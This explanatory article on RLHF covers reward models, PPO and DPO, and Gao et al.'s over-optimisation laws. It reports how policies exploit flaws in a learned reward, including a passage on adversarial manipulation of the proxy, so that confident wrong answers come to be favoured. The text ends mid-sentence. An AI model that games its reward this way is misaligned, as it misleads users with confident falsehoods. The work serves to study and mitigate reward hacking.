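# Reward over-optimisation and confident errors in preference-trained language models

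## How language models are trained on preferences, and what a confident error is

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers of chat assistants first train the network on a very large body of text, then train it again on human judgements about which of its responses are better. This second step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It helped turn text predictors into products that answer questions, and it remains one of several stages in training current models. The resulting assistants sometimes give fluent, confident answers that are wrong, and researchers disagree about which part of the training is responsible.

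In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. Both were wrong, and nothing in the answer marked it as a guess. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title and year. The researchers also asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

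### From demonstrations to a reward

After pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush and moves on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training stages added, answers in two sentences.

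Supervised fine-tuning makes the first part of that change. People write good responses to sample prompts, and the network trains on them with the same loss as in pretraining, which is minus the log of the probability it gave to each next token. Only the response tokens count towards the loss. From here on, it helps to think of the network as a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

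The best-known early version of the full method is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example responses to some 13,000 prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Ideal responses take a long time to write, and people find it much easier to say which of two responses is better, so the contractors also ranked the model's own outputs, four to nine at a time, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

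A preference label records only which answer was preferred, not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The preferred answer was GPT-4's, which was more up to date, but also longer, more polite and more cautious.

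Developers then train a reward model on these comparisons, to score how much people would like a response. It is usually a copy of the language model with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the response that won, y⁻ for the one that lost and r for the score. Then

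P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the loss for each comparison is minus the log of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the two scores are equal, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A score therefore has no absolute meaning and is not the probability that the response is true.

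Noise in the judgements also affects the scores. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers. The scores depend on the labellers' instructions too. Where the criteria conflicted, labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers said that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

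### Optimising the policy

In the last step the policy writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores them. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected reward. In the second, π₀ is the policy's starting point, normally the fine-tuned model, and KL is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It measures in nats how far the policy has moved from π₀. The constant β sets the penalty per nat. With β at 0.05, the setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a response that has become a hundred times more likely has a log-ratio of 4.6, which subtracts 0.23 points from its reward.

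According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), one reason to use the penalty despite that drawback is to keep responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are less trustworthy for responses further from its training data. These scores are a proxy reward, which training optimises, while the gold reward stands for what is really wanted. Reward over-optimisation means optimising the proxy past the point where the gold reward starts to fall. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to mitigate this.

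The objective has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose two responses start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the more confident one 0.1 points higher for no good reason. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy makes that response about seven times as likely as the other. A 0.5-point difference makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a small error in the reward model can still have a large effect on the policy's outputs.

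The simplest way to pursue the objective is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy.

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A token's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point, and PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative advantage. To estimate the advantage, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the desired direction, the objective becomes flat and provides no gradient to move it further.

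REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does not use a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If one response in four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful response gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1/3. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is similar, but it normalises rewards within the group and uses PPO's limit on the size of updates.

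Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model as well. It turns the exact solution around, so that the log-ratio between the policy and its starting point plays the part of the reward, and puts that into the comparison loss:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

DPO therefore needs no critic and, in its basic form, no new samples from the model. It still relies on the same comparisons and the assumption that a single score for each response explains them.

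Much recent training instead uses verifiable rewards, which come from checking the answer, for instance against a known solution or by running a program through a test suite, with no learned reward model. *PaperGym* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to train reasoning after pretraining. Liu and colleagues point out that these rewards have less noise from human disagreement, but successes can be rare, and a checker captures only a narrow idea of quality. Many systems use both kinds of reward. Lambert recounts that the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use. The distinction is not always sharp. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains research agents with GRPO on whether the final answer is right, but another language model judges this, and a stronger one judges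 the doubtful cases.

### One response as a series of decisions

So far a response has counted as a single action with a single reward, which is how Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up. Generation can also be treated as a series of actions, one per token. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added, so the transition involves no randomness. In the *Safe RLHF* (2023) version, the reward model contributes only at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. Developers normally don't discount future rewards, so the final score counts in full for the first token as well as the last.

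In the dissertation answer, the model first committed to naming a dissertation, and later to a title and a year. A low score at the end does not show which of these choices lowered it. Working this out is called credit assignment. RLOO and GRPO don't attempt it within a response, and give every token the same advantage. PPO does, using a critic that estimates the value function, which is the expected final reward from each partial response.

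A wrong answer early in a response can also lead a model to make false claims later in it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then an explanation containing a false claim. When shown their own mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 identified 87%. So on many of these questions, the false claim came from continuing in line with an answer already given, rather than from a simple lack of knowledge.

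### What counts as a confident error

A confident error is a wrong answer given with confidence, but "confidence" has three meanings in this literature. It can be stated confidence, as when a model writes that it is 95% sure. It can be the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, regardless of any doubt expressed in the text. Or it can be an assured tone, with specific details and no hedging.

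An answer's tone, its stated confidence and the probability the policy assigns to it often don't match. The dissertation answer has an assured tone but no stated confidence. The three birthdays were also given without a hedge, but the policy produced a different date in each of three attempts, which suggests that it assigned none of them a high probability. Probability is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. In free text, the same claim can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them.

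When confidence is expressed as a number, the standard test is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Dawid's comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Expected calibration error summarises the mismatch in one number. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that are right, and average the absolute gaps, weighted by group size.

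Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on six of them and gets three of those right, a gap of 40 points. It states 60% confidence on the other four and gets two right, a gap of 10 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28.

A model can have a low calibration error and still make confident errors. If it states 90% confidence on each of ten answers and gets nine right, its calibration error is zero, but the wrong answer is still a confident error. Calibration error also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because it uses only the absolute size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct.

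Early evidence on preference training is mixed. OpenAI histograms reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses on tasks such as summarisation, where everything should come from the input, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, InstructGPT also tended to give true but uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods.

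Researchers have proposed three explanations for the confident errors that remain, and more than one may be right. First, the learned reward may be a flawed proxy, so that optimising hard for it favours responses that look right to people over responses that are right. Second, the learning algorithm may credit the wrong tokens or learn from unstable value estimates, even where the reward is sound, because it receives only a single reward at the end of a long response. Third, models may have learned to guess, because pretraining leaves gaps in their knowledge of rare facts and most grading gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

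## The view that the reward is at fault

On this view, the training works but the target is wrong. A reward model learned from a limited number of noisy human choices overrates some responses and underrates others. The optimiser uses only the score, so it cannot distinguish high-scoring responses that are good from those that are overrated. The harder it searches for high scores, the more likely it is to end on an overrated response.

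*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing the highest-scoring of many responses to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated, so the winner pays too much. Similarly, the response with the highest score has probably been scored too high.

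A better learning algorithm would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because it would get closer to the highest-scoring response. The general principle is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, because the reward is a learned model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. Answer A is right, B is vague, and C is wrong but sounds confident. Before preference training, the model gives A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.599 and C with probability 0.001. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 2.

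The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(proxy reward / β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation of the proxy reward.

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.599 | 0.001 | 0.402 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.354 | 0.004 | 0.651 | 0.638 |
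| 0.5 | 0.819 | 0.166 | 0.015 | 0.849 | 0.804 |
| 0.25 | 0.859 | 0.024 | 0.117 | 1.094 | 0.742 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.982 | 1.982 | −0.964 |

The proxy reward rises throughout. The true reward rises at first, peaks at about 0.85 when β is near 0.36, and then collapses. Early on, most of the change is a shift from B to A, which both rewards favour. C's probability always grows by a larger factor than A's, but it starts so low that this hardly matters at first. The ratio of C's probability to A's grows by a factor of exp(1/β), so C overtakes A, which starts out 400 times as likely, once β falls below about 0.17.

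Best-of-n sampling shows the same pattern. With ten samples, the expected true reward is 0.974, because the samples probably include A but not C. With 1,000 samples, C appears 63% of the time and is selected whenever it does, so the expected true reward is −0.265.

This reward model would do very well in testing. It correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, and its scores correlate at 0.98 with the true rewards. It misjudges only one answer, which the starting policy gives once in a thousand tries, so a dataset of comparisons would almost never include it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, likewise argues that RLHF can amplify errors in a learned reward.

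Confident errors can also become more common while training is still improving the model on average. At the best value of β, the share of C is already about 37 times its starting value. So the reward could be responsible for some confident errors even if developers always stopped training before the true reward began to fall.

The policies in the table are exact solutions, so the example doesn't depend on misassigned credit or unstable value estimates. But it does assume the reward model's flaw. If the reward model had overrated B instead, the same optimisation would have produced vague answers. Experiments are needed to show whether hard optimisation exposes errors in real reward models, and whether those errors favour confident falsehoods.

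### How the gold reward rises and falls

Researchers had often noticed over-optimisation before they measured it carefully, because measuring it takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human judges. This gold-standard model was the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

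They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score along the way. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

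R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. This β is not the KL penalty, which has the same symbol elsewhere. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and β sets how quickly the gains run out.

The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β), and it falls to zero at twice that distance. For PPO, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain there is βd, and it falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond these zero points, the optimised policy has a lower gold reward than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the PPO formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They tried alternatives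 without that defect, but these fitted less well, extrapolated less well or needed an extra constant.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000, so 60 times as many samples add only about 4 nats. A peak at d = 2 would mean a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still held. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. They found no equally good formula for the proxy score.

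Results on individual questions are less regular than the averages. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 sampling returned "A sponge", while best-of-100 returned a statement that a tornado is a swirling cloud of air full of sharp debris. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than the sponge answer (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48).

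Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. As their size increased, β fell smoothly for both methods, and for PPO the researchers could use a single value of α for every size. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

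Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to over-optimisation. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If over-optimisation is a search for flaws in the reward model, a more capable policy should find them sooner. The result counts against the simplest version of that argument, in which a stronger policy always over-optimises a fixed reward model more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

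PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to achieve the same gain and to lose it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods optimise. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two curves looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

Best-of-n sampling has no critic and updates no weights, so it can't give credit to the wrong token. The gold reward still peaked and then fell when this method was used. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without a flawed learning algorithm, though one may make it worse.

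Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, which they had switched off in their other PPO runs. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model by limiting how far the policy moves, and doesn't steer it towards better responses.

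### Noise and the forms of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues explain their curves with David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. Let X be the gold reward of a response and let the proxy be X + Z, where Z is random noise independent of X. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score x is

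E[X | X + Z = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The ratio at the end gives the share of any increase in the proxy score that is real. The rest comes from favourable noise, an effect known as the winner's curse. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, half of the increase is real, and if its variance is three times as large, a quarter is real.

That ratio stays above zero however poor the proxy is, so a response with a higher proxy score always has a higher expected gold reward. Selecting for noise makes the gains smaller than predicted from the proxy scores but can't turn them into losses. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a simulation of this case. With a proxy whose correlation with the gold reward was only 0.5, choosing the best of 4,096 candidates still achieved 50.2% of the gain possible with a perfect judge.

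By contrast, the proxy in the three-answer example had a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward, and optimising it still led to a very bad result. Under hard optimisation, the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed, particularly among the highest scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model is optimal for best-of-n, for any n, if it ranks every pair of responses correctly. The gold reward can therefore fall only if the reward model gets some rankings wrong.

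Extremal Goodhart could produce such a fall. As optimisation continues, the policy's responses become less like those in the reward model's training data, and the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. They think extremal Goodhart accounts for most of the β term in their formulas, and so for the decline.

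Khalaf and colleagues built an artificial version of this case, in which the proxy equalled the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when the error affected only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, a more cautious selection method yielded about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with around 50 or more samples.

In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it more informative. The same might be true of a confident tone. People who know the answer have less reason to hedge, so confidence may correlate with accuracy in the responses annotators see. A policy can learn to sound confident far more easily than it can learn the facts it lacks.

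In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 series models were too weak to do this, and they cautioned that their laws might not hold for models that could.

### Checked answers and human ratings

The gold reward in these experiments was a score from a model. On mathematics and programming problems, researchers can check the answers instead. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, checked 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored every response with several recent reward models and simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 samples.

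They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The highest of n scores is then roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). With few samples, the group with the higher mean usually wins. With many, the group with the larger spread does. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, accuracy rises and then falls, and the wrong answers catch up at roughly

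n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

The crossover is very sensitive to the spread of scores. If right answers score two points higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 2 brings it down to about seven. The unequal spread is still a kind of noise, but it violates the variance ratio's assumption that the size of the error doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

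Real reward models often fit this description. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, and in 71% of cases they had the higher average while wrong answers had the larger spread. With one eight-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy over all the problems rose from 33% with 32 samples to 39% with 8,192, and it was still rising at the end. But on the problems where over-optimisation occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Some fall was inevitable, because Yano and colleagues had picked out those problems for showing over-optimisation, but its size shows how badly selecting answers by reward score can go wrong on particular questions.

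These results support a weaker version of the argument than Gao and colleagues' curves do. The average was still improving at 8,192 samples, where the KL divergence is about 8 nats. With newer reward models the peak may just come later, as one would expect if β falls as reward models improve. PPO can also move a policy much further than best-of-n sampling, so the average could still start to fall under training. But a developer who looked only at the average would miss the problems on which more optimisation produced more wrong answers.

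The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a checker generally does more harm by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In best-of-n sampling, for example, if a right answer gets too low a score, another right answer may be chosen instead, but a wrong answer with a very high score will be chosen every time it appears.

Human ratings so far cover only the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gave more weight to items with higher proxy scores and measured how the average human rating changed. In theory, for small changes, the gain is approximately

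A√KL + B · KL.

Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, this has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The correlation between proxy scores and human ratings determines the size of A relative to the spread of the ratings. B depends mainly on how people rate the items with extreme proxy scores, so two proxies with the same correlation can lead to different curves. Including B reduced the average prediction error by 6% to 34%, depending on the dataset.

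But Choi and colleagues tested the formula mainly at KL divergences up to 0.10, and up to 0.20 on some of the data. Choosing the better of just two samples produces a divergence of 0.19. Their work shows with real human ratings that gains can start to level off early, but the range they tested is too small to show whether the gains later turn into losses.

### A gold standard that is itself a model

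In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model stands in for human judgement but only imitates it. For example, the answer selected for the riddle from 30,000 samples was that a pothole is a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave this wrong but authoritative-sounding answer a score of 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, a sponge.

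Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also warn that different reward models may have correlated errors. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same confident falsehood, the gold score will keep rising when it should fall. The score could also fall too early if the gold model wrongly marks down good responses that are unlike anything in its training data. The measured peak may therefore come later or earlier than the point where people would start to notice a decline.

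There is a reasonable case for using a gold reward model in place of human judges. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a small reward model imitating a large one resembles a large reward model imitating people, who are more complicated still. The method also saves a great deal of money, and most later studies have used it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates human labels with a gold model of seven billion parameters, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a gold model to judge which responses win. Khalaf and colleagues also use one in their experiments on trained reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a test in what it calls a "non-synthetic setting", but GPT-4o replaces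 the human judges in that test.

Using a judge from a different developer may not remove the shared errors, because judges' errors can carry over between model families, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Lambert describes another approach: split the human preference data in half and train two reward models, one on each half, using one for optimisation and the other for testing. This can reveal errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but not a preference found in both, such as a liking for confident answers among the labellers.

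The gold model's labels were also more consistent than those of human labellers, who often disagree. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the labels were noise and best-of-n sampling began to do worse beyond 16 samples. With real labels, over-optimisation could start much sooner than Gao and colleagues' curves suggest.

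Gao and colleagues measured gold scores, and Yano and colleagues measured whether answers were right, but neither measured how confident the winning answers were. A wrong answer can get a high score because it is long, well formatted or close to the correct solution. Blaming the reward for confident errors therefore requires evidence that real reward models, or the people whose choices train them, tend to score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant or correct one.

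## The view that the learning algorithm is at fault

Even if a reward model scored every finished response correctly, the learning algorithm would still have to solve credit assignment, which means working out how much each token contributed to the score. On this view, confident errors can arise because the algorithm credits the wrong tokens or relies on inaccurate learned estimates of each token's value.

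### One score for thousands of tokens

The credit assignment problem is much older than language models. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, attribute it to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward, and trace the term to Marvin Minsky in 1961. In text generation, the delay after each token lasts until the end of the response. The KL penalty arrives sooner, but Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it carries no information about how to raise the final score.

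Responses have also become much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, gives about 500 tokens as the typical length of a response to an easy mathematics question. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In one set-up for software agents, a single attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

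The simplest solution is to give every token the same credit, as REINFORCE and GRPO do. Suppose the first 400 tokens of a response are a correct argument, but the response ends in a false claim and earns a reward of 0. Uniform credit makes the 400 good tokens less likely as well as the claim. If another response contains a false step but reaches the right answer, uniform credit makes the false step more likely. Zhang calls this a "crude approximation" that still works for shorter responses.

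Crediting each step by whether the final answer is right works because the mistakes cancel out over many samples. Suppose that at some point in a solution a model is equally likely to write a sound step or a false one. It gets the right answer 80% of the time after the sound step and 40% of the time after the false step, so its average reward from that point is 0.6. Measured against this average, the false step gets credit of +0.4 when the answer is right and −0.6 when it is wrong. Its mean credit is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.2, which is how much the false step lowers the expected reward from the 0.6 average.

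So uniform credit is right on average but very noisy. In this example, the credit for the false step has a standard deviation of 0.49, more than twice the size of the effect. If a token changes the chance of success by only one percentage point, it takes about 10,000 samples to bring the standard error down to half the effect. A language model rarely writes the same long passage twice, so training can't average the credit over repeats of a passage and has to rely on the network generalising between similar ones.

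Even perfect credit assignment would not penalise some false steps, because it judges each step by its effect on the reward rather than by whether it is true. If a model makes a slip that it always corrects later, the slip has no effect on the final reward and isn't penalised.

### What a token is worth

A fairer measure compares what happens after a token with what would have happened otherwise. Let R be the final reward and s the prompt plus the text so far. The value function is then V(s) = E[R | s], and Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a] is the expected final reward once the policy has written token a. The advantage is the difference:

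A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so Q(s, a) is the value of the longer text. A token's advantage is therefore the change it makes in the expected final reward. Researchers could measure this by returning to the same partial response many times and sampling different continuations, but doing so for every token would take a great deal of computation. The measurement is harder still when an agent uses tools or websites, because rerunning the text doesn't restore the state of the website. Zhang gives an artificial case with a hidden factor, where it is impossible to tell from records of the text, the actions and the rewards whether an action helped or did harm.

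PPO uses a critic instead. Its basic quantity is the temporal-difference error,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where r_t is any reward received at step t and γ is the discount on future rewards. Here V is the critic's estimate, not the true value. For a response with γ = 1 and no reward before the end (leaving out the KL penalty), δ_t is just the change in the critic's prediction when the policy adds a token. At the last token, it is the actual reward minus the critic's last prediction.

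In the example above, an accurate critic's prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.4 at the false step, so δ is −0.2. If the model then recovers and gets the answer right, later tokens raise the prediction from 0.4 to 1 and share a credit of +0.6. The total is still +0.4, the same as the credit that the uniform method would give to each token, but the false step now receives negative credit even in a response that succeeds, without any averaging over other responses.

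All this depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.7 after the false step, δ would be +0.1, and training would make the step more likely.

### How the final reward fades

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman and colleagues, is a compromise between trusting the critic and waiting for the actual outcome. It adds up the temporal-difference errors from the current token onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

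Â_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token's credit depends only on the change in the critic's prediction at that token. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the predictions in between cancel, leaving R − V(s_t), the final reward minus the critic's prediction. This estimate doesn't require an accurate critic, because an error in V(s_t) shifts the credit for every possible next token equally. But it is noisy, because everything later in the response affects it.

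*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives λ = 0.95 as the common default in preference training. With γ = 1, the weight on the final reward then halves about every 14 tokens. For a token 100 places before the end, the weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. *VAPO* (2025), which presents a PPO variant from ByteDance, describes this as "effectively zero". At 1,000 tokens from the end, the weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³. So for nearly all of a long response, the estimated advantage consists of the critic's predictions.

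The small weight does no harm if those predictions are accurate, since Schulman and colleagues show that setting λ below 1 introduces bias only when the value function is wrong. However, they consider bias worse than noise. More samples reduce noise, but even with unlimited samples, a biased estimate can stop the algorithm from converging or lead it to a solution that isn't even a local optimum.

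The default λ comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their total varies widely. Yuan and colleagues question whether a critic needs this default when there is one well-defined score at the end. They point out that the critic normally learns with the same λ as the policy, so the final reward fades from its training targets too.

The reward then travels back through the response slowly. Suppose a critic stores a separate value for each position in one fixed response that always earns a reward of 1. The values start at zero and move fully to their new targets in each round of training. With λ = 0.95, the estimate for a position 1,000 tokens before the end takes about 50 rounds to reach half its correct value, and one 20,000 tokens before the end takes about 1,000. A neural network can be quicker because what it learns about one passage carries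 over to similar ones, but the policy also changes during those rounds, which changes the values the critic has to learn.

Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model adds another error. Developers train the reward model to score complete responses, and Yuan and colleagues found that it tends to give lower scores to text that breaks off early. As a critic, it therefore predicts more reward as a response gets longer. Each temporal-difference error is then too high, and because these errors add up, early tokens get more undeserved credit than late ones. Yuan and colleagues blame this for responses getting shorter in training, even though the rule-based checker that set the reward was unlikely to favour short answers.

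Yuan and colleagues propose training the critic with λ = 1 and keeping 0.95 for the policy. *VAPO* also sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the response length and α is a constant. For long responses, the final reward's weight at the first token is then about e^(−1/α), regardless of length. Chan and colleagues instead distribute the score across tokens according to the reward model's attention to them when producing it. They prove that a policy that is optimal under the redistributed reward is also optimal under the original one. The changes to the critic and to λ do not change the reward, so if any of these methods reduces confident errors, the learning algorithm is probably at least part of the cause.

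### Learning values from other values

The critic belongs to a larger family of methods known as approximate dynamic programming, which solve sequential decision problems with learned, inexact value functions. Dynamic programming starts from the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, this says that the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

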